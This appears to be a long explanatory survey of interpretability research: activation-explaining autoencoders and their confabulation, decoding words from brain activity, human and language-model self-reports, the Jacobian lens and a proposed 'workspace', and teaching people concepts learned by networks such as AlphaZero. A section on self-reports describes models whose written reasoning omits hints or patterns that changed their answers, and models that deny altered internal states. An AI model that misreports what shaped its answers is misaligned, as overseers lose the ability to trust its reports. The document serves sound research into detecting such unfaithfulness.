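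The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a direct test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries for two NLAs, as usual for the first and with instructions to make every statement false for the second. After training, the first NLA explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still wrong. But when every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed that sentence from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

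Claude nearly always quoted the final word of the passage correctly in the false summaries, which may account for much of the score. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each summary, which is about the final token, explained 67% of the variance.

Even a normal NLA often makes things up, which researchers call confabulation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a passage about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. In a single description, the NLA gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they share some letters with "Grizzell", so they could still help a reconstructor recover the activation.

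Lek and colleagues checked the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the passage. Another language model that read only the descriptions still chose the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In three NLAs they trained themselves, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs.

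The figures from Lek and colleagues overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation itself. A correct report that the model was about to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported because the word had not yet appeared in the text. The singer's three names can't be explained this way.

### Which checks help

Broad claims are more reliable than specific ones. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varies too much to show whether a particular claim is true.

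Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer encoded information in its choice of words rather than in their meaning. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The information therefore seems to lie mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text. The text could still be false, because if the verbalizer consistently wrote "Norway" for Peru and "Peru" for Norway, a French translation would preserve the swap.

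Researchers can check a claim about the passage by reading the passage, but they need another method to check claims about the model's reasoning. In one case, they rigged a calculator to return 492. Claude used it, but ignored the result and correctly answered 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. Anthropic uses NLAs in safety tests before releasing models, mainly to suggest explanations that researchers then check by other means.

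A good explanation should also help to predict what a model will do when its input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with thousands of edited prompts. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function's results in 26 of 30 answers when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Another language model had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour, and it did no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's output included a statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

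### Words from brain activity

Brain researchers have an advantage here, because they often know what a participant was seeing, hearing or trying to say. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories that people heard in a scanner. A language model generated possible wordings, a second model predicted the brain activity each would produce, and the researchers kept the wordings whose predicted activity best matched the scan.

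In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) used brain activity to generate written descriptions of scenes that people had watched. Six Japanese volunteers viewed short videos in a scanner. For each volunteer, Horikawa trained linear decoders to predict, from brain activity, a language model's vector for a caption of the video. To describe a new video, the method started from a meaningless placeholder. In each of 100 rounds, a second language model proposed changes of wording, and the method kept the candidates whose vectors were closest to the decoded one.

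About half the time, the resulting description matched the correct video's captions better than those of 99 other videos, compared with 1% by chance. When volunteers recalled a video from memory, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best of them. These results used scans averaged over five repetitions. Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference to accuracy, so the method did not depend on volunteers silently describing the scene. As with Chalnev's 1,000 activations, a description can match the right video best and still get many of its details wrong.

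Implanted electrodes allow much finer decoding. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with paralysis who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. When participants imagined saying words, their brain activity showed patterns similar to those for words they tried to say aloud, but weaker. Three of them then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them. The word error rate measures decoding errors as the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence.

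| Vocabulary | Participants | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 3 | 14%, 24% and 33% |
| 125,000 words | 2 | 26% to 54% |

Decoders usually need data from the person who will use them. Kunz and colleagues trained each participant's decoder on up to an hour of imagined speech as well as earlier recordings of attempted speech. Recordings from outside the skull avoid surgery but are much noisier. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) combined data from 723 people reading or listening across three languages, and found that accuracy kept improving with more data.

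Related models have less need for separate readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA generally still works on retrained versions of the model it was trained to read, though they did not study this closely. This is probably because retraining leaves most of the original directions in place. The same explanation would not apply to a reader moved from one person's brain to another's, because the two brains did not start from a common set of weights.

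### How much the language model adds

A speech decoder typically combines two scores for each possible word, one for how well it fits the brain recording and one for how likely it is in the sentence according to a language model. Suppose someone imagines saying "I put on my bat", and the recording fits "bat" three times as well as "hat". If the language model rates "hat" ten times as likely after "I put on my", the combined odds are ten to three in favour of "hat", so the decoder writes a sensible sentence with the wrong word. In most sentences the language model's scores correct mistakes, so a low error rate doesn't show how much of the text came from the brain.

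Weakening the language model can help show whether decoded text reflects the brain activity. Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count shapes of a particular colour on a screen, without telling them to use inner speech. They decoded the activity with a language model that allowed only numbers and ignored their order. This model would have produced numbers from any recording, but because it ignored order, the numbers' tendency to rise during the count had to come from the brain activity. When participants thought freely about a topic, such as a favourite film quotation, the full decoder produced mostly gibberish with a few plausible phrases. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish these phrases because they could not tell whether the phrases matched what the person had been thinking.

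Horikawa tested where the word order of the descriptions came from, since the same words can describe a bird eating a snake or a snake eating a bird. Shuffling the words of a description made it match the decoded brain activity less closely. When the decoders were trained on captions with shuffled words, the method produced incoherent strings, so the language model was not simply turning any input into sensible sentences. Horikawa still calls the method an interpretation of brain activity rather than a literal reconstruction, because the captions and language models also shape the result.

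The hardest test for any of these methods is content that a language model would not guess. Li and colleagues tested their readers on such content, using fictional people, and the readers failed. Horikawa's videos came from the web and were not designed to include unusual events, such as a man biting a dog, so it is unknown whether the method would describe such events correctly.

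## Why people and models cannot fully report what they know

People and language models can both answer questions about themselves, such as how they added two numbers or why they preferred one option to another. These self-reports are often wrong, even when the person or model does the task itself well. If they were reliable, asking questions would be the easiest way to learn what a brain or network stores in distributed patterns, without having to decode it from outside.

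### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. At twice the speed, the same tilt needs a curve only a quarter as tight. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

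Polanyi called knowledge tacit when a person cannot put it into words. Dennett used the same word for knowledge that a system has without representing it explicitly. Knowledge can be tacit in Polanyi's sense but not in Dennett's. For example, face cells represent a face's position along particular directions, but nobody can find out those positions by introspection.

Distributed storage can't be the whole reason people are unable to report some of what they know. A pattern over thousands of connections is not a sentence, but the name of the French capital is also spread over many connections, and people report it without effort. Reporting also depends on whether the processes that produce speech can use the activity that a stored pattern produces.

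### False accounts of one's own reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, 52 people compared four pairs of stockings laid in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen for the knit or the workmanship. None mentioned the position, and when the interviewer suggested it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

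In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Learning pairs such as "ocean–moon" roughly doubled how often they gave a related answer, such as Tide when asked to name a detergent. They explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behavior with the same general theories they use to explain other people's. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving students files about a job applicant that differed in details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee. The students rated her and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence someone. The students' accounts closely matched these guesses but mostly did not match the details'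 actual effects, except on ratings of her intelligence.

The stockings experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. About 21 of the 52 people chose the pair on the far right, and 13 would have done so by chance. Most of those 21 may therefore have been correct when they denied that the position affected their choice. The effect appears only across many people's choices, and each person saw the stockings once.

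Studies of choice blindness avoid this problem because researchers can check each person's explanation separately. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then usually handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it, but in three of the 15 trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

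Split-brain experiments show how people can give plausible but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. Surgeons sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one such patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half at the same time. He then pointed to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain had no information about the snow, but instead of saying he didn't know why he had chosen the shovel, he gave a plausible reason based on the information that half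 did have.

### What people can report

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that people can accurately report the information they are attending to, especially if they think aloud while working. Reports go wrong when people answer later, or when they are asked for a cause that never entered their attention. In many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described, people were asked for such a cause.

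Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 aloud might say, "Four sixes are 24, write down the 4, carry the 2." A psychologist can check this account against the person's pauses and mistakes, since forgetting to carry the 2 leads to a predictable wrong answer. But the person can't report how they recalled that four sixes are 24.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, accept both sets of findings. They think people can genuinely introspect, but largely only on slow, step-by-step computations. They also cite evidence that a visual illusion can change what people say they see without necessarily changing how their hands move.

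### Claude's account of how it adds

Language models can give similarly false accounts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92, while a parallel path worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

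Claude's explanation probably differs from its method because it learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence. Training rewarded any internal method that predicted the right sum, but the explanations in its training text came from people, who describe carrying the 1. That schoolbook method justifies the answer but doesn't describe how Claude reached it. The students who rated the job applicant seem to have done something similar when they explained their ratings with a theory that anyone could have supplied.

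Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text is available for the model to use in producing the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if the information in the prompt reaches the answer through that reasoning. The reasoning should determine the answer and include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and altering the reasoning should change the answer. If the answer comes directly from the prompt, the reasoning may look convincing even though it had no effect on the answer.

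Researchers test whether models report what influences their answers by planting an influence whose effect they can measure. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions that followed a pattern, for instance that the right answer was always option A. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that such patterns systematically influenced the models' answers to new questions, but the models never mentioned the patterns in their written reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

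*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Ericsson and Simon similarly held that people's reports are more trustworthy when the task depends on the steps they describe.

### Asking a model about its own activations

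Researchers can test a model's self-reports by setting an internal state themselves and asking the model about it, which is impossible with people. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls this concept injection. To make a vector for "all caps", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations for text in capitals and subtracted the activations for a control prompt. He then added the vector to Claude's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

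Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the internal state, so a different state would have produced a different report.
3. The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
4. It comes from a representation of the state, and is not just the state's direct effect on the choice of words.

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. If someone strengthens the concept "love" in a model that has just written "I am thinking about", the next word may well be "love", whether or not the model has represented its own state. Asking the model whether there is an unexpected thought makes such a direct effect on the answer less likely, because strengthening "love" does not by itself produce the word "yes". Lindsey did not show directly that this condition was met.

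Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and notes that the models often added unverifiable details, which they may have made up.

Another of these experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But when he also added the vector for "bread" to Claude's activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude was therefore using its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, and altering them led it to the wrong conclusion.

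Later studies disagree about what such detection shows. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without editing its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when their instructions explained the difference. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that reports tampering whenever an activation vector is too long could detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own states.

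*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found an even simpler explanation in Llama-3.1-8B, where injections made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. The researchers then asked the model which of ten sentences had received the injection, which a tendency to say yes could not help it answer. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when they injected the concept in early layers.

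*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined a larger model, Gemma3-27B, which never reported an injection when there had been none. Some of the model's features responded to many kinds of disturbance and suppressed other features that would otherwise have made it answer no. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This may explain why models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) could notice an injection but guess the wrong concept, often a common and concrete one such as "apple". Models can also mistake where a concept came from. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models given a picture often reported an injected concept as something visible in it.

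A denial is not good evidence either. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, their answers were no better than guessing. Yet a linear probe on the same activations detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident when its activations had been altered.

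Training seems to account for some of the denials. In Gemma3-27B, removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised correct detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that denied injections even though its middle layers carried clear signs of them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false reports. A model's reports about itself therefore depend partly on what its training and prompt suggest such a model would say.

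### The Jacobian lens

A model may be able to report only some of its internal activity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the reportable part with a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds the directions in the model's internal activity that tend to make it say a particular word, now or later.

Suppose one slightly changes the activation vector *h* at one layer and token position. The model's final vector then changes too, both at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, each entry of the final vector changes by a weighted sum of the changes to *h*, and the table of these weights is called the Jacobian. The researchers computed it for many pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of text and took the average:

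*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), for *t*′ at or after *t*

In its last step, a model scores every possible next token by multiplying the final vector by a table, *W*, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The product *WJ* therefore gives each token a direction in the earlier layer. To read an activation vector, one multiplies it by *J*, rescales the result as the model normally would, applies *W* and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

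The averaging picks out directions that make a word more likely across many contexts. Suppose a layer has two units. Raising the first makes "spider" more likely in every passage, while raising the second makes it more likely in half of the passages and less likely by the same amount in the other half. The second unit's effects cancel, so the lens direction for "spider" uses only the first. The lens can therefore miss activity that strongly affects the output but whose effect varies by context.

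For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped how far the model's internal vector extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else in the vector unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

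In a small reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* (2026) also found "spiders" at the top of the list in layers 22 to 24 of 34. It shows the reading but not a swap.

### The small part that reaches speech

The lens gives more directions than the layer has dimensions, so enough of them could rebuild almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the "J-space" as the set of vectors that a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added in positive amounts. In the swapping experiment mentioned earlier, the small component was the part of a concept vector that 16 lens directions could best rebuild. It accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance but had much more effect than the remainder.

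Claude's task was to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the pure lens directions succeeded 88% of the time, swapping the J-space part 59%, and swapping the remainder 5%. The 5% rate fell to zero when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance and about a quarter of the whole vector's length, but the researchers scaled both parts to the same size before using them. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part works better at equal strength, but it may not do so at its natural strength. Some advantage in naming things was also inevitable because the lens selects directions for their effect on words, so evidence from other tasks is more informative.

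In one of these tasks, Claude was given a Spanish passage that did not name its language. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space across the tokens of the accompanying question. Claude then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

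In every task, Claude was using the fact that the passage was Spanish, but the swap affected only the tasks that required naming the language or reasoning about it. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings for all the tasks, so its presence did not show that a task depended on it. The swap also left the passage unchanged, so Claude could presumably continue it directly from the Spanish words.

Information can also enter the J-space on request. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it keeps count of the characters to break each line in the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens readings during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The count resembles tacit knowledge while Claude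 is only breaking lines, but Claude can state it when asked, whereas a cyclist can't state the rule for steering.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but barely fell on sentiment judgements and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing out the steps could apparently replace some of the work Claude would otherwise have done in the J-space, which is a reason to expect written reasoning to be more faithful on problems that need it.

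Neel Nanda repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. For facts that needed two steps, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, perhaps because pairs such as France and Paris have related directions. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thought might be due to mistakes in the replication or to a less capable model. Nanda was still persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations to test in other ways.

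### Comparison with the brain's workspace

The term "workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, most of the brain's processors work in parallel without our awareness. At any moment, a network of neurons with long connections selects a little of the information in these processors and makes it available to all of them. People can then talk about it, remember it and reason with it.

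Dehaene and Naccache see several similarities between the J-space and the workspace in people. The model can report the J-space's contents, although the researchers chose them for this reason. The J-space contains only a small part of the model's activity, many other parts of the network read from it and write to it, and different tasks can use the same item in it. For example, swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across several categories, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. As in people, deliberate reasoning depends on the workspace, but many routine tasks do not.

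They also describe four main differences:

When a person becomes aware of a faint stimulus, brain activity suddenly strengthens and spreads after about a quarter of a second. This is called ignition, and a stimulus at the threshold of awareness either triggers it or doesn't. Dehaene and Naccache thought that the first draft of the Anthropic paper had not shown anything like ignition in Claude. The researchers then gave Claude inputs that blended two country names. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply between the two countries. This switch is one sign of ignition, but it doesn't show the self-sustaining activity found in brains.

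Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. In Claude, about 25 lens directions were typically active at once, but many of these were different words for parts of one idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer, so the real difference in capacity may be much smaller.

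In the brain, recurrent loops between regions can keep a thought active for as long as it is needed. A transformer passes information through its layers only once per step. Its successive layers can do some of what a loop does, and it can also write a token and read it back, but it has no activity of its own between inputs.

The theory predicts that the brain's workspace relies on dedicated neurons with long fibres, concentrated in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The J-space instead consists of directions across ordinary units that also do other processing. Dehaene and Naccache think that brains probably evolved special cells for this purpose, but they note that recent recordings from the prefrontal cortex suggest there may be overlapping directions there too.

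Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, draw a narrower conclusion in the same set of commentaries. They find strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. But these could have become available through separate mechanisms, just as noticeboards in different buildings can all be public without forming one system. More evidence is needed to show that the representations belong to a single workspace.

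These experiments do not settle whether Claude has experiences, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) does not claim that it does. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it available in this way, while many philosophers think that availability and experience are different. The results are relevant to self-report whichever view is right.

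### When to believe a self-report

One way to check a self-report is to ask whether an outsider could have given the same account. People who had never seen the job applicant's file could predict the reasons the students would give, so the students' accounts were poor evidence of any inner access. A stronger check is to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Claude's answer about the sport passes this check, because it changed when the researchers changed the sport in its activations. But the answer reveals only the content that reached the J-space, not how Claude chose that sport.

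Reports about experience are much harder to check. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space while Claude described its own stream of consciousness, Claude still wrote fluently, but its language became flatter and more mechanical. Its language changed in the same way when it described the feelings of an imagined person waiting for bad news. The J-space therefore supports vivid writing about experience whoever the subject is, so vivid descriptions are not good evidence that a model is observing its own states.

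Training can make some self-reports more accurate. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, that had learned to give particular weights to different factors in a decision. The correlation between the weights they reported and the weights they used was 0.54 and 0.50 respectively, and rose to 0.74 and 0.75 after training on accurate explanations. These reports may still come from stored knowledge of how the model usually decides, rather than from observing a decision as it happens. A person may similarly know from experience that they buy too much when hungry. Ferrara trained a model to detect changes to its activations almost perfectly, including changes in directions not used in training. But both kinds of training need correct answers, so researchers must first find out what happened inside a model without asking it.

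## Teaching people what a network has learned

Even when an expert or a model can't explain how it does something, an outsider may be able to work out the method and teach it. Teaching is different from describing an internal state or explaining a decision. For example, a network might detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Researchers describe an internal state if they find, say, a direction in activation space that responds to burst blood vessels. They explain a decision if they show a doctor why the network flagged one patient's photograph. They teach a skill only if the doctor then gets better at judging new photographs without the network's help.

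Explaining a network's decisions to people does not guarantee that they learn what it has learned. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs in three tasks: alone, with a network's verdict, and with boxes around the patches that had most influenced the verdict. The boxes helped explain individual decisions, but none of the tasks tested the ophthalmologists later without the network, so the study did not measure whether they had learned from it.

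*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Warren and colleagues that tested what people learn from explanations. People studied predictions from the Widmark equation, a one-line formula for blood alcohol, and then made predictions about new cases. They scored 63.6% after seeing explanations of what would have changed each result, 61.4% after seeing explanations of its causes, and 59.0% in the control group. Explaining individual cases taught them little, even though the formula was simple.

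### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers need to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, when the visible difference is in a swelling the size of a pinhead. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often say they have no idea how they decide, which makes the skill a standard example of tacit knowledge.

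Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, turned much of this skill into a page of instructions. Biederman had looked at a set of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without seeing what distinguished the sexes. The researchers then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the critical area in each picture. They noticed that the swelling inside the circles was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

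Novices judged the 18 pictures twice, and half of them read instructions in between. The instructions, which took about a minute to read, explained where to look, compared the male swelling to a ball or watermelon, and described the female one as flat or like an upside-down pine tree. Five professionals judged the same pictures.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices given instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
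| Novices given none | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | not tested |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests that the professionals respond to much the same contrast, although they could be using another cue that fails on the same pictures.

The novices had not become better than the professionals at sexing chicks. The pictures deliberately included rare and difficult types, and a professional can press on a live chick to make the shape clearer. The novices had also never handled a chick. But the study shows that people's inability to state a rule is poor evidence that no short rule exists.

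### Getting rules out of experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers often tried to get such rules by interviewing experts. They were building expert systems, programs that diagnosed diseases or looked for minerals by applying long lists of if-then rules. The interviews were so slow and unreliable that engineers spoke of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Experts left out steps they no longer noticed, or gave textbook rules they didn't follow themselves. Biederman and Shiffrar partly avoided this problem because Carlson only had to point, and they could put what he showed them into words themselves.

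Engineers could also have a program derive the rules from solved cases. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky found that rules derived this way diagnosed soybean diseases better than rules obtained from an expert. People could read the derived rules because the rules used properties that people had chosen, such as the condition of the leaves.

A neural network also learns from cases, but it develops its own features. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this "conceptual engineering" by the network. Its example is an image classifier that was trained only to name whole objects but came to represent wheels, windows and car bodies. People therefore face the same bottleneck in getting knowledge out of a network as they did with an expert.

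### New chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

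For a given position, they recorded a layer's activations along the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and along worse ones, then looked for a vector *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the worse continuation. Among the vectors that met these conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which favours vectors that use few units. Taken literally, the conditions would also allow a vector of zeros, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides.

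Suppose a layer has three units and the minimum gap is 1. The preferred continuation gives the activations (3, 2, 0) at the first step and (2, 0, 2) at the second, while the worse one gives (2, 1, 1) and then (1, 1, 1). The second and third units are each higher in the preferred continuation at one step and lower at the other. The first unit is higher by 1 at both steps, so the method returns (1, 0, 0). A real concept vector has thousands of entries and must separate the preferred continuation from several worse ones.

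This procedure produced many vectors that were useless or already familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in three ways:

1. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. They tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
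3. They tested whether a concept was new. They derived one set of directions from the network's activations for AlphaZero's games and another from its activations for human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions always rebuilt its vector more accurately than the human ones, whatever number of directions they used. This removed another 27.1%.

The third test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games, but it can't rule out that a human player has already had the idea.

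The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. The published results are anonymous:

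| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

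Across all 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, the reported numbers of gains and losses imply a value of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but by a modest margin.

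A more serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the student networks and the novices who judged the chicks. Some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the second round, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. Studying any set of AlphaZero's surprising moves might also have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

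Schut and colleagues describe the concepts only roughly, for example as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, and admit that it is not clear exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, then examples can teach a skill that nobody has managed to describe precisely.

### X-rays, retinas and blood samples

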